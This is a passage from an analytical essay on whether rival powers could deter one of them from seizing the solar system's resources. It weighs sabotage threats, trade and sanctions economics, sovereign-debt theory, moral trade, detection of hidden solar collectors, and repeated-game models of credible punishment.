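With two equal powers, an f of 0.9 and a k of 0.5, the other power needs only a 17% chance of stopping a grab. With ten equal powers, an f of 0.5 and the same k, the others need a 70% chance. Unlike later punishment, early force can also return the resources to their unclaimed state. The powers could then resume the agreement, and patience would again help sustain it.

### Threatening mutual destruction

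A power that could not stop a grab in space might threaten the offender's people on Earth instead. It might warn its rivals that it will start a nuclear war if they shut it out of space. As long as all the powers live mainly on Earth, any of them would lose nearly everything in such a war.

The threat would be irrational to carry out. Suppose power A has seized most of the solar system and left power B alone on the Earth. B's citizens are no poorer than before. If B attacks, it loses its citizens and recovers none of the resources. Its leaders would have to choose their own deaths over living safely with very little of the galaxy, and A would probably guess that they would not. This is an extreme form of the problem Fudenberg and Maskin faced with punishments that hurt the punisher, because nobody could reward B afterward for going through with it.

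B has a better reason to fight if it expects A to use its new resources to dominate the Earth as well, because B could then lose what it already owns. Suppose B believes there is a 30% chance that A will eventually destroy or conquer it, and that a successful attack on A's space programme would remove this danger. Leaving aside the value of the lost resources, B should be willing to accept up to a 30% risk that its attack leads to mutual destruction. An attack on A's cities would almost certainly exceed that limit, but an attack on a launch site or an unfinished swarm might not, so B could threaten the latter more convincingly.

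Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a similar limited threat for AI development. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that bid aggressively for sole dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, but the punishment is much smaller and removes the advantage the offender was trying to gain. Sabotaging the launch site of a state that was trying to seize space resources would do the same.

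Nuclear weapons could protect the offender too. If B sabotaged A's launch site, A might retaliate. B would also be the first to use violence, and A could say that it had attacked nobody and only built something in empty space. A power with a secure nuclear arsenal might therefore be able to launch its equipment openly.

B's arsenal would also have to survive. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even an early superintelligent AI would struggle to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival realised what was happening. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* agrees that a first strike would be too risky to attempt, but says a state with a large technological lead might succeed. The attacker would have to find every silo, mobile launcher, bomber and submarine and destroy them all at the same time, or cut them off from their commanders. It could try to find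 the submarines by filling the oceans with autonomous sensors, which a power with rapidly growing industry might be able to build.

Even a secure arsenal would lose much of its effect as A moved its industry and population off the Earth. A proportional power that already had most of the Sun's energy would hardly notice losing the two-billionth that reaches the Earth. It would be deterred only by concern for the people still living there, or for something else on the planet that it could not replace.

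Threats can influence a negotiation without being fully believable. *Tom Davidson's Shortform* recommends that middle powers keep their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack because it gives them leverage, not because they should ever use it. A might offer B a few per cent of space to eliminate even a 1% chance of nuclear war, which would be plenty if B's goals were modest. But B would have to make the deal while A still had much to lose on Earth, and would need some assurance that A would honour it afterwards.

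## What withheld cooperation costs a self-sufficient power

If a power has seized most of the solar system's energy and its defences are now too strong to attack, the others can still refuse all dealings with it. How much it loses from this depends on the cooperation premium k. To deter one of two equal powers that could seize 90% of everything, k has to be at least 0.8, so isolation would have to remove about 44% of the value the offender's holdings could have had.

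Nobody has measured k for a power in space. The closest available comparison is economists' estimates of what countries would lose by giving up foreign trade.

### The loss from ending trade

In many standard models of trade, the loss depends on only two numbers, as Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare showed in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?* (2012). One is λ, the share of a country's spending that goes on home goods. The other is the trade elasticity θ, which is roughly the percentage by which imports fall, relative to purchases of home goods, when the cost of trading rises by 1%. A country that stops trading altogether loses a fraction of its real income equal to

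**1 − λ^(1/θ).**

The simplest case is a world in which each country makes one distinctive good. If foreign goods become more expensive, a country's real income falls according to how much of them it buys. Its people also switch towards home goods, and from the size of that switch we can infer how much the terms of trade have worsened. Together, these effects mean that real income falls by 1/θ per cent for each 1% rise in λ, the share of spending that goes to home goods. Ending trade raises this share to 1 and multiplies real income by λ^(1/θ), where λ is the share before trade ends. When θ is high, home goods are good substitutes for foreign ones and the loss is small.

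The formula also holds in models where trade changes which firms survive or which goods a country makes, but it relies on some strong assumptions, including balanced trade, a single factor of production and a particular form of demand for imports.

In 2000, imports made up 7% of American spending, so λ was 0.93. With θ between 5 and 10, Arkolakis and colleagues estimated that ending trade would cause a loss of between 0.7% and 1.4% of income. If θ were 5, a country that spent 30% of its income on imports would lose 6.9%. Because k is the gain from trade relative to income without it, k equals λ^(−1/θ) − 1. With θ at 5, k is about 0.015 for the United States and 0.074 for the second country. For k to reach 0.8, a country would have to spend about 95% of its income on imports.

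More detailed models give larger losses. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2013), in *Trade Theory with Numbers*, a draft of a handbook chapter published the following year, applied several of them to 2008 data on 33 countries and the rest of the world. Converted into k, their estimates look like this:

| Economy | One sector | Many sectors | Many sectors, traded inputs | The same, with scale effects and differing firms |
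|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| China | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 3.5 |
| Hungary | 0.09 | 0.42 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Average loss | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

*Cooperation premium (k) implied by the estimated loss from ending trade*

Losses rise with the number of sectors because a country may be able to replace foreign clothes easily but not foreign chemicals. They rise further with traded inputs because more expensive parts raise the price of domestic goods too. In the last column, a bigger market also supports more varieties of products, and each new variety makes others cheaper to produce.

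A few of these figures pass 0.8, but the largest are fragile. China's k jumps from 0.13 to 3.5 with no change in how much it trades, and the model that produces the jump also implies that Russia would be 7% better off without trade. To get finite answers from the models with scale effects, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare had to replace the real pattern of input purchases with an average one. They also explain that the many-sector models assume people keep spending a fixed share of their income on each kind of good, so a country that can't make one of them at all suffers an infinite loss. This may be a fair description of Hungary trying to make every part of a car next year, but it is a poor description of a power that has had decades to learn and can manufacture nearly anything.

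The United States and Japan have each cut themselves off from foreign trade in the past. Douglas Irwin estimated in 2005 that the American trade embargo of 1807–1809 cost about 5% of national income. In a study published the same year, Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown used Japan's opening in the 1850s to estimate that trade would have added at most 8 or 9% to the country's income. Both economies were far less able to replace imports than a modern one, though they also had less to import.

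An offender's size would give it a further advantage. If trade has no costs and the variety of goods an economy makes is proportional to its size, λ equals the economy's share of the world's resources. With θ at 5, a complete embargo would cost an offender with nine-tenths of those resources 2.1% of its income, and a victim left with one-tenth about 37%. If the world's resources are worth 1 under free trade, the offender gets 0.88 alone, compared with the 0.5 it would have got by keeping the agreement.

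### What the others could refuse to supply

Besides trade in goods, the other powers can withhold ideas, insurance, help with joint projects and recognition of the offender's claims. They can also refuse to bargain over how space should be used, which is different enough to need separate treatment.

Ideas might seem the most valuable of these, because one discovery can improve the use of every resource a power has. That also makes it worthwhile for a large power to rediscover them. Working out a better solar collector takes the same effort whether the power plans to build a hundred or a hundred trillion. A large power would have plenty of energy for research, but it might be short of time. If rediscovering the others' secrets took 50 years, the delay would hurt an impatient offender but hardly matter to a very patient one.

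Withholding scientific knowledge may also eventually stop working as a punishment. Forethought describes technological maturity as the point at which a society has discovered essentially everything it could. Two powers that had both reached it would have no scientific knowledge left to trade, though they might still want each other's cultural works, such as music.

Insurance is worth little to a power this large. If a power with logarithmic utility faced a 1% chance of losing half its resources, insurance at a fair price would be worth about 0.2% of those resources. The others couldn't provide it anyway, because half the offender's holdings would be 0.45 of the total and they own only 0.1 between them. The offender could do better by spreading its industry over many places than by buying insurance.

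If others recognised the offender's claims, it could spend less on defence. In the earlier example where a defender needs a fifth of its attackers' effort, permanent war with everyone else reduced the offender's payoff from 0.9 to 0.88, so peace is worth at most about 2%. Recognition could matter more for distant galaxies that nobody has reached, but an offender with most of the Sun's energy would be well placed to reach them first.

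Joint projects are harder to assess. Few projects would be possible with all the solar system's resources but impossible with 90% of them. The exceptions are projects that need particular participants, such as a settlement that everyone accepts as legitimate, which a power could not obtain however much solar energy it had.

Leaving such things aside, a k of about 0.1 seems a reasonable guess for a technologically mature power, and it could easily be lower. With two equal powers, a k of 0.1 would deter a grab only if the offender could seize no more than 55% of the resources. To hold the offender to that share, the rival would have to respond within about three and a half months if industry doubled every year, or about nine days if it doubled every month.

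### Debtors who save what they owe

Economists have found a similar weakness in another threat to withhold cooperation. A government that borrows abroad can often refuse to repay, since its creditors have no army or court to compel repayment. The traditional explanation of why it repays is that nobody would lend to it again if it didn't. But Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argue that lending to small countries has to rest on sanctions that creditors can apply directly, because a reputation for repaying cannot support it.

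A country whose harvests alternate between good and bad could borrow 47.5 in every bad year and repay 55 in every good one. At 5% interest, its debt would swing between 100 and 50. The loans would let it eat well every year.

In a good year, when it is due to repay 55, the country could default and put 45.2 of that money in a foreign bank. A year later the deposit would have grown to 47.5, the amount the country would otherwise have borrowed. It could do the same in every later good year. The country would have as much to spend in every bad year as before, and 9.8 more in every good one. It would never need another loan, so the threat to refuse one would not deter it from defaulting. Lenders who foresaw this would not have lent to it.

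The general proof, in Bulow and Rogoff's 1988 working paper, covers random shocks and any pattern of repayments. Let W be the market value of all the country's present and future output, D the value of the repayments it is expected to make, and m the highest ratio of D to W that the debt contract ever allows. The country waits until its debt reaches this ratio, defaults, and from then on aims to hold savings worth mW − D. These savings never fall below zero, because D never exceeds mW. To maintain them, the country pays in less each year than it would have paid its creditors, by a fraction m of that year's output. The country therefore gains by defaulting unless m is zero, which means that no debt is possible.

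The result assumes nothing about what the country wants except that it prefers more to less. But the country must be able to invest its savings at the market return and have them pay out in the same bad years as the loans, which is why the proof allows it to buy insurance with cash in advance.

Debt becomes possible again if creditors can do more than refuse to lend. Bulow and Rogoff show that if creditors can disrupt a defaulter's trade, the country can borrow at most the expected present value of the damage they could do. The same limit applies if a default might start a trade war or spoil the country's reputation in other dealings, so a small trade war supports only a small debt. Bulow and Rogoff concede that a country might find its existing lenders more efficient than new ones, or that investors might respond to a default by doubting the health of its economy, but they doubt that either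 effect could explain much real lending.

Later economists questioned whether the defaulter's savings would be safe. In *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (2000), Kenneth Kletzer and Brian Wright assumed that lenders can break their promises too. A defaulter then has nobody it can trust to hold its money, so it has a reason to stay with its old lender. Christian Hellwig and Guido Lorenzoni's *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt* (2009) assumed that no country can commit to repaying. Interest rates can then be so low that saving is a poor substitute for borrowing, and some debt survives.

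Neither reply helps much against a power that has seized space resources. It doesn't need to trust a bank, because it holds its wealth behind its own defences, and its solar collectors keep producing energy whatever the interest rate. This puts it in a stronger position than the debtor, except that everybody may refuse to deal with it, while the debtor can still buy what it wants from anyone who takes cash. Unless somebody agrees to supply what the others withhold, the offender has to produce it itself.

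Suppose it can do this by spending a fraction c of its resources. It then has (1 − c)f left to use, with the same advantages that cooperation would have brought. It will keep the agreement only if

(1 + k)s ≥ (1 + k)(1 − c)f, or c ≥ 1 − s/f.

The cooperation premium cancels out, so the outcome depends on how hard cooperation is to replace. With s at 0.5 and f at 0.9, the offender comes out ahead if replacing the others' help takes less than 44% of everything it has, even if cooperation would multiply the value of its resources by ten. Many very useful things take few resources to replace. People would die without clean water, for example, but most spend very little on it.

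### When the leader would rather not trade

A large enough power might even welcome being cut off. Tom Davidson, in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), considers an economy in which AI and robots do all the work. Such an economy can use its output to build more AI and robots, which produce more output and improve technology, so its growth might speed up as it gets bigger.

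In Davidson's simple model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ has grown by time t to

Y = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t),

where a is a constant. This means that its growth rate is always proportional to its size. Suppose a leader has 60% of world output and the rest of the world has 40%. If they trade freely, they grow as a single economy and the leader keeps its 60%. If they don't trade at all, the leader grows faster from the start. By the time it is ten times its original size, the others have grown only two and a half times, and the leader has 86% of the total. When it is a hundred times its original size, it has 98%.

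This works only for a leader with more than half of world output. A country with 25% that refused to trade would fall further behind the rest of the world, provided the other countries kept trading with one another. Withholding cooperation can therefore severely punish a small offender but help a large one pull ahead. Davidson thinks the United States could exceed half of world output if it led in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%.

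No country makes everything it needs, so an end to trade would hurt even the leading power. Advanced chips are made in many steps across different countries, and the United States would have to rediscover how to build machines that only the Dutch company ASML now makes. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everybody's output to a third. A leader that began with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half, and it could make up the loss with about 1.6 doublings. That would take 19 months if output doubled every year, or seven weeks if it doubled every month. It could also reduce its dependence gradually, or use the threat of leaving to demand better terms.

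The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that ideas spread. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, and they can take apart any robot or phone it sells. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so US companies would make the most money by directing production abroad, and the new machines would end up there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales by its own firms. A complete embargo by the other powers would stop many of those sales without the government having to act.

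A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to stop once AIs have replaced the human researchers who might spy or change jobs. The commenter concludes that even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, unless the others attacked it or imposed an extremely strong trade embargo.

That exception seems important because, before a power can build its own chips and robots, it could lose far more than 10% to an embargo, and the loss would come when its lead was most vulnerable. Suppose an offender has twice as much industry as its only rival and is on course for two-thirds of the solar system. If an embargo cuts the offender's industrial capacity to a third of its former level and leaves the rival's unchanged, the offender falls behind and can expect only 40%. If both lose the same proportion, as in Davidson's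 example, the expected split doesn't change. So the other powers would need to make sure in advance that the offender depended on them more than they depended on it, and to act before it had stockpiled what it needed.

Accelerating growth can't continue forever. Davidson expects the leader to run out of things to discover eventually, and the others to catch up unless the leader has already seized the solar system's resources. By then, refusing to trade would no longer affect anyone's technological progress, and the small losses estimated earlier would apply.

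### Sanctions in practice

Governments have often tried to change one another's behaviour by withholding trade, with mixed results. In the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues judged that sanctions were at least partly successful in 34% of 204 episodes since the First World War. The success rate was about half when the sanctioning government wanted a modest change of policy, and about a fifth when it wanted to stop a military adventure, which is closer to reversing a seizure of resources in space.

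Even 34% may be generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He thought force had settled 18 of the others. The Global Sanctions Data Base, which Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues introduced in 2020, shows success rates rising until 1995 and falling since, while the use of sanctions has grown. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the International Monetary Fund forecast that sanctions and the war would shrink the Russian economy by 8.5% that year. It shrank by less than 2%, then grew by about 4% in each of the next two years, helped by military spending and by oil sales to countries that had not joined the sanctions.

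These records leave out the cases that matter most for deterrence. Suppose 100 governments are considering some forbidden act, and the threat of sanctions dissuades 80 of them. The other 20 go ahead, and two later give in. The policy has worked 82 times, but anyone who studied only the sanctions imposed would find a success rate of 10%. The governments that go ahead are the ones that expect to withstand the sanctions. Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) found evidence of this selection effect, since disputes that ended at the threat stage produced larger concessions than those in which sanctions went into force.

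The sanctions record is also biased in the other direction, because most sanctions are imposed by large economies on much smaller ones. An offender with 90% of all resources would reverse that relationship, and there is no past case of small countries successfully isolating an economy nine times the size of their own. The record therefore supports threatening a power before it seizes resources, while it still depends on others, but offers little hope of making it return them afterward.

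### Bargains between value systems

The best reason to think that k could be large is that powers could gain from trading promises rather than goods. They may want different things from the universe, and each may care a great deal about what the others do with their part. If they trade promises about how they will use their resources, each could get far more of what it values.

Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, describes exchanges of this kind, in which people with opposing beliefs make commitments that each side regards as an improvement. The exchanges depend on disagreement. If one person cares mostly about littering and another mostly about recycling, each can please the other by changing a habit with little sacrifice. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* (also part of MacAskill's *Better Futures*, 2025) applies the idea to whole galaxies. If most people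 were content with a pleasant, familiar sort of utopia in the Milky Way, a minority who wanted to create as much happiness as possible could take all the other galaxies, and both groups could have a future close to the best they could imagine.

Technology would not make such bargains obsolete. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some ordinary reasons for trade, such as differences between investors' forecasts, to weaken because everyone would have superintelligent advice. But groups could still prefer different places or kinds of star system, and some would want their share sooner than others. AI could also enforce agreements and search for bargains that people would never have found.

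To see how large k could be, suppose two powers each have half of all resources and care only about what happens, not where. One wants beings to be blissful and the other wants them to be wise. If they act separately and neither values what the other does, each achieves half of its ideal. If they agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise, each might achieve a larger fraction, h. The premium, k, is then h/s − 1. If h is 0.95, k is 0.9, which is enough to deter a power that could seize 0.9.

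More generally, (1 + k)s is simply h, so a very patient power will keep the agreement if

**h ≥ f.**

The condition no longer depends on the number of powers. Ten equal powers, any of which could seize half, need a k of 4, which ordinary trade could hardly provide. A shared project that gave each of them half of its ideal would be enough, though it might be difficult to find one that satisfied ten different moral outlooks even halfway.

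Bargains like this look least promising with the powers that most need deterring. MacAskill and Moorhouse think large gains are unlikely between views on which twice the resources are always twice as good. Each such view probably favors a very particular use of matter and energy, and a compromise between two of them would be far from both. Similar values can make the problem worse. People who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because nobody can worship both gods at once. Powers that value resources in this proportional way also have the strongest reason to seize them, while powers with modest goals could bargain easily but need little deterring.

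Some bargains are also hard to withdraw as a punishment. Forethought discusses moral public goods, such as ending poverty or factory farming, which many people want for moral reasons but would each rather let others fund. Suppose ten powers share total resources of 1 equally, and each values a unit spent on such a good, by anyone, half as much as a unit spent on itself. Acting alone, each spends its whole share on itself and gets 0.1. If they all spend everything on the good, each gets 0.5, so k is 4.

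Suppose one of the ten seizes half of everything. If the other nine keep funding the good, the offender gets 0.5 from its own resources and 0.25 from theirs, for a total of 0.75, which is 50% more than it had under the agreement. To punish it, the nine would have to stop funding something they believe in, and their own payoffs would fall from 0.25 to about 0.06. The same problem arises with the blissful and wise beings. After a grab, the victim would achieve only 10% of its ideal alone, but 95% if it made the original bargain with the offender. To punish the offender, it would have to refuse that bargain forever, and this would only keep the offender at 90% of its ideal instead of 95%.

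A power that cares about what happens everywhere is also open to a much uglier punishment, in which its victims use their remaining resources to create things it hates. If the offender thought a unit of resources used that way did four times as much harm as a unit used well did good, victims with a tenth of all resources could cut its payoff from 0.9 to 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider such threats a serious danger, because carrying out even a few could destroy much of the future's value, and they recommend trying hard to prevent them, even at considerable sacrifice. An agreement that relied on such threats would endanger the future that the long reflection was supposed to protect.

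A power considering a grab before the reflection has another reason to hesitate, because it doesn't yet know what it will want. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people may be more willing to accept a fair process while they don't know where their own thinking will lead. Suppose a power expects a k of 0.9 if its values prove compatible with its rival's, and 0.1 if they don't. If it could seize 0.9, it would have to be at least 87.5% sure of compatibility to keep the agreement. If it could seize at most 0.7, 37.5% would be enough.

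## Whether the others would notice and carry out the punishment

A threatened attack or boycott deters a grab only if the other powers would notice the breach in time and carry out the threat. A power planning a grab could hope they would fail at either step.

### Hiding a grab

An attacker who has to stay hidden can be exposed by a single mistake. If a plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 10% chance of exposure, it has only a 12% chance of staying secret to the end. This problem is sometimes called the attacker's dilemma, in contrast to the defender's dilemma in computer security, where defenders have to stop every attack because one success is enough for the attacker.

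Whether this deters anyone depends on the gain from succeeding (G), the loss from being caught (L) and the chance of being caught (p). Cheating doesn't pay if pL is at least (1 − p)G, or

p ≥ G / (G + L).

If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to be 90%.

Larger seizures are also more likely to be detected, and a power that seizes much of the Sun's energy can't hide it for long. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that none had as much as 1% of its light intercepted by surrounding matter. If astronomers can rule out interception on that scale around other stars, they should be able to detect it on a far smaller scale around the Sun.

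The offender's best hope is that the others will notice too late. If there are two equal powers and industry doubles every year, a rival that responds within a month limits the offender to 51% of the resources, while a late response lets the offender take 90%. To deter a very patient offender, the chance of an early response must be at least 91% if the cooperation premium k is 0.1, but only 39% if k is 0.5.

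Stone thinks a swarm could pass for an asteroid-mining operation at first. The collectors would be only millimetres thick and almost invisible from Earth when edge-on. They could stay near the asteroid for a long time, and their owner could say that they were powering the mine. An asteroid on the far side of the Sun would be even harder to watch. Even so, Stone gives only a 20% chance that somebody could disguise a swarm this way, and not for long.

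Even that may overstate how much could be hidden if the other powers have telescopes away from the Earth. A collector that faces the Sun is edge-on to the Earth only when the Sun and the Earth are at right angles as seen from the collector. This never happens beyond the Earth's orbit, and inside it the alignment soon passes. A telescope a quarter of the way round the Earth's orbit could also see most of what the Sun hides from the Earth. The cover story is harder to deal with than the camouflage, because the others could see every panel and still disagree about what the panels were for.

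Superintelligent AI could make secrecy easier. If 1,000 people work on a secret project and each has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in any year, the chance that somebody exposes it within four years is 98%. If AI systems do the work and only five people know, the chance falls to 2%. The AI might also build factories underground or in parts of space that nobody monitors, and invent weapons that its rivals don't know to look for.

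This is a serious objection if one power's AI is far ahead. If the others have similar systems, they can use them to search. A buried factory must also get rid of its waste heat, so it would probably have to stay fairly small until its owner was ready to reveal it.

### From noticing to responding

Let A be the area of the offender's collectors when the others notice them, and B the area that a rival can put in place R years later. If industry doubles every D years, the offender will then be

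M = (A/B) × 2^(R/D)

times as large as that rival. The years of secret growth matter only through A.

Suppose a rival notices a swarm of 10 square kilometres and has 5 square kilometres of its own working six months later. If industry doubles every year, the offender ends up with 74% of the total. If it doubles every month, the offender gets more than 99%. But if the rival could have spotted the swarm at a thousandth of that size, the offender would get only about 11%, even with monthly doubling. Better telescopes can therefore make up for a slow response if the rival is willing to act on such early evidence.

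Acting on early evidence means more false alarms. If the powers have a 0.1% chance each year of mistaking honest mining for a grab, they have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 years. They can apologise for a mistaken boycott and resume trade, but if they respond by seizing resources themselves, one mistake can end the agreement.

### Joining the grab

An offender should nevertheless find seizing resources the easiest response to believe. Suppose there are five powers, and the offender is four times as large as each of the others when they are ready to respond. If none of them responds, the offender takes everything. If all four start building, it gets half and they get an eighth each. A rival that held back while the other three joined in would get nothing. Each rival therefore does better by joining in, whatever the others do, and needs no reward for it. In this respect, joining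 in resembles the punishment in Friedman's folk theorem, where everyone returns to the equilibrium of the one-shot game.

The earlier estimates of the seized share f already assume this response, so it can't count as an extra deterrent. The response also destroys what the agreement was meant to protect. The rivals could promise to leave their new claims unused, but they would have to use a good part of them to keep up with the offender.

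A race might waste resources as well. Hanson models colonists who travel between "oases", such as stars, build up their strength at each one and then launch "seeds" towards the next. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. After many generations, the colonists at the frontier are those who put all their effort into staying there. On average, only one of the seeds launched from each frontier oasis survives to settle another. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves most of the slow-burning trunks.

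Hanson's model only works if there are many generations and the colonies act independently. Sandberg points out that settlers who travel long distances in one journey would pass through far fewer generations, giving competition less time to shape their behaviour. Hanson also leaves out possible coordination between colonies. His later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

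A race can be wasteful even without many generations. The online discussion *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* describes a simple contest in which two players each own half of one galaxy and burn some of it to compete for a second. Each player wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total burned. In equilibrium, each burns a quarter of a galaxy and wins half of the second, ending with three quarters of a galaxy. If they had split the second galaxy peacefully, each would have had a full galaxy. Ten players would together burn 90% of the first galaxy.

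Others in the discussion doubt that a real race would consume so much, since a small fraction of a power's resources could launch an enormous number of probes at nearly the speed of light. The physics mostly supports them. Even the most energy-intensive of Armstrong and Sandberg's launch plans would use 11,400 years of the Sun's output, about two millionths of its remaining output. Raising a probe's speed from 99% to 99.9999% of the speed of light takes about 116 times the energy and, over a billion light-years, gets it there about 10 million years sooner. A further tenfold increase in energy saves only about 1,000 more years. But the powers could keep adding warships after extra speed stopped being useful, and the contest might then still consume a large part of what they were fighting over.

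### Why a boycott has no natural end

A power that punishes an offender by joining the race gains from doing so. If it promised to stop trading with the offender instead, it needs another reason to carry out the punishment, because it also loses from the lost trade.

Fudenberg and Maskin give the punishers a reason to act by following a limited punishment with a small permanent bonus for them. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with a payoff of 101 from a breach, the punishment would have to last about 50 periods.

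It's hard to see where the bonus would come from after a grab. An offender that kept its resources would also be much richer when cooperation resumed than it was before. If two equal powers have a k of 1 and one seizes 0.9, the offender gets 0.9 per period under a permanent boycott, less than the 1 it would have had under the agreement, but 1.8 once a temporary boycott ends. If it discounts the future by 0.1% a year, a temporary boycott would have to last about 2,200 years to deter it.

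The others could instead promise to end the boycott when the offender gives up what it took, and share part of that among themselves as the bonus. Otherwise the boycott has to go on more or less forever, and the punishers never collect their bonus.

### Punishing those who break the boycott

The remaining incentive is the threat of punishing anyone who goes on trading with the offender. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) shows that the rules for this can be simple, with one plan for normal times and one punishment for each player. A player faces the same punishment whatever it did wrong, and if it resists, the others start its punishment again from the beginning. An optimal penal code, in Abreu's terms, is the set of the worst punishments that the players could believably carry out.

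In a boycott, such a code would cut off the offender, then anyone who traded with the offender, and so on. But in Abreu's model, the players face the same game after every breach. A grab of space resources changes the size of the markets, so a victim who trades with the offender may no longer care much about being cut off by the other victims.

Suppose that one of ten powers has seized a share of the resources and the others have divided the rest equally. In the earlier model of costless trade, with an elasticity of 5, each power's income is proportional to the fifth root of the total resources of everyone it trades with, including itself. If one victim breaks the boycott, its income changes as follows:

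| Offender's share | Others still trade with the boycott-breaker | Others cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +7% | −12% |
| 50% | +15% | +2% |
| 70% | +27% | +20% |
| 90% | +58% | +56% |

When the offender has 30% of the resources, the threat of being cut off by the others should keep each victim in the boycott, but at 50% it no longer does. At 90%, a victim that breaks the boycott gives up a market with a tenth of all resources for one with more than nine-tenths, so losing the others' trade hardly hurts it. For the same reason, as the earlier trade estimates showed, boycotting so large an offender reduces the victims' incomes by a much larger share than the offender's.

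Even when the offender has only 30%, the boycott could collapse if enough victims left at once. Six of the nine would have to leave together, because those six and the offender would form a larger market than all nine victims do without the offender. The remaining three would then have good reason to follow. The offender could offer to compensate the first few to leave, and each victim might hurry to leave if it expected the others to do so.

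This trade model overstates the problem if the punishers can offer one another something the offender can't, such as protection or recognition of their claims. It may also understate the problem, since the offender could have made private arrangements with some punishers before the grab. A penal code would have to cover those arrangements too, and the other powers would have to find out about them.

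### When everyone would rather forgive

All the victims might also decide together to end the boycott. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, study punishments that the players can agree to call off. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. Suppose the players threaten to respond to a breach by defecting for ever. Carrying out the threat would leave each with 0 per period, so either could suggest forgetting the breach and returning to 2 each, which would make both better off. A player who expects this has little reason to fear the threat.

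The players can avoid this problem with a punishment that benefits the victim. For a few rounds, the offender cooperates while the victim defects, so the offender gets −1 each round and the victim gets 3. Then both return to cooperation. The victim does not want to end the punishment early, and the offender accepts it because resisting would only restart it.

Farrell and Maskin's general condition for two patient players requires that, while the offender is being punished, the injured player get at least as much as it would under the agreement and the offender get less, even if the offender resists as well as it can. *A Note on “Renegotiation in Repeated Games”* (Günther, 2017) corrected a mistake in the proof that this condition is sufficient.

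A boycott fails this test, since the victim of a grab also loses from it. The nearest alternative is to go on trading on terms that favour the victim. Suppose that two powers have equal agreed shares, that cooperation always adds k to total resources of 1, and that they can divide the gain in any way. After seizing f, the offender gets f without a deal. If it also receives a fraction β of the gains from renewed cooperation, a very patient power will keep the original agreement only if

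(1 + k)/2 ≥ f + βk.

| Offender's share of the gains after a grab (β) | k needed when f = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| 25% | 1.6 |
| 40% | 4 |
| 50% or more | No k is high enough |

If the victim takes all the gains, the offender is no better off than under a complete boycott, so the victim can hold the offender to its minmax value and profit from doing so. But if they split the gains equally, the cooperation premium has no deterrent effect, however large it is, because the offender still receives half the gains, as it would have under the agreement.

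The victim may get less than an equal split, because it has far fewer resources than the offender and so probably needs a deal more urgently. If there are several victims, the offender can also invite them to compete. One might demand all the gains from trading with the offender, then find that its neighbour had settled for a small part. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions are right for three or more players, because smaller groups could make their own deals.

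A threat of punishment would be more believable if the victim refused on principle to trade with the offender. If its citizens would never accept such trade, its leaders couldn't make a deal even if it would make everybody richer. But the powers would have to expect this resentment to last for thousands of years.

### How many powers a treaty can hold

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, applies the same test to large groups. His paper *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) finds that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can do little better than no cooperation. His later paper *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) gives a simple formula for how many members a fully cooperative treaty can hold.

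In Barrett's model, N identical countries each decide whether to help protect something they share, such as the climate. If z of them help, each helper gets dz − c and each of the others gets bz, where c is the cost of helping, d is the benefit a helper gets from each country that helps, and b is the benefit a non-helper gets. Every country would rather let the others do the work, but all are better off if everybody helps.

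A country that breaks the treaty must make amends by helping for one period while the others don't. Each of the others gets b in that period. If they forgave it and resumed helping straight away, each would get dN − c. They will carry out the punishment only if b is at least dN − c, which means that

N ≤ (b + c) / d.

As N grows, the punishers give up more by suspending cooperation, and they become more tempted to forgive.

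The treaties that would do the most good are therefore the hardest to sustain. With 150 countries, b and d equal to 1, and c equal to 149, each country gains only 1 when everybody helps, and a treaty can keep all 150 as members. If b and d are 3 and c is 4, each would gain 446, but a treaty can keep at most two, because a threat by 149 countries to each give up hundreds of units to punish one would not be credible.

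Barrett also considers countries that always keep the agreements they sign. This hardly helps, because they are still free not to sign. In the second case, two countries would sign and the other 148 would benefit from their efforts without helping. So even a treaty that AI systems enforced perfectly would not solve the problem of getting every power to join.

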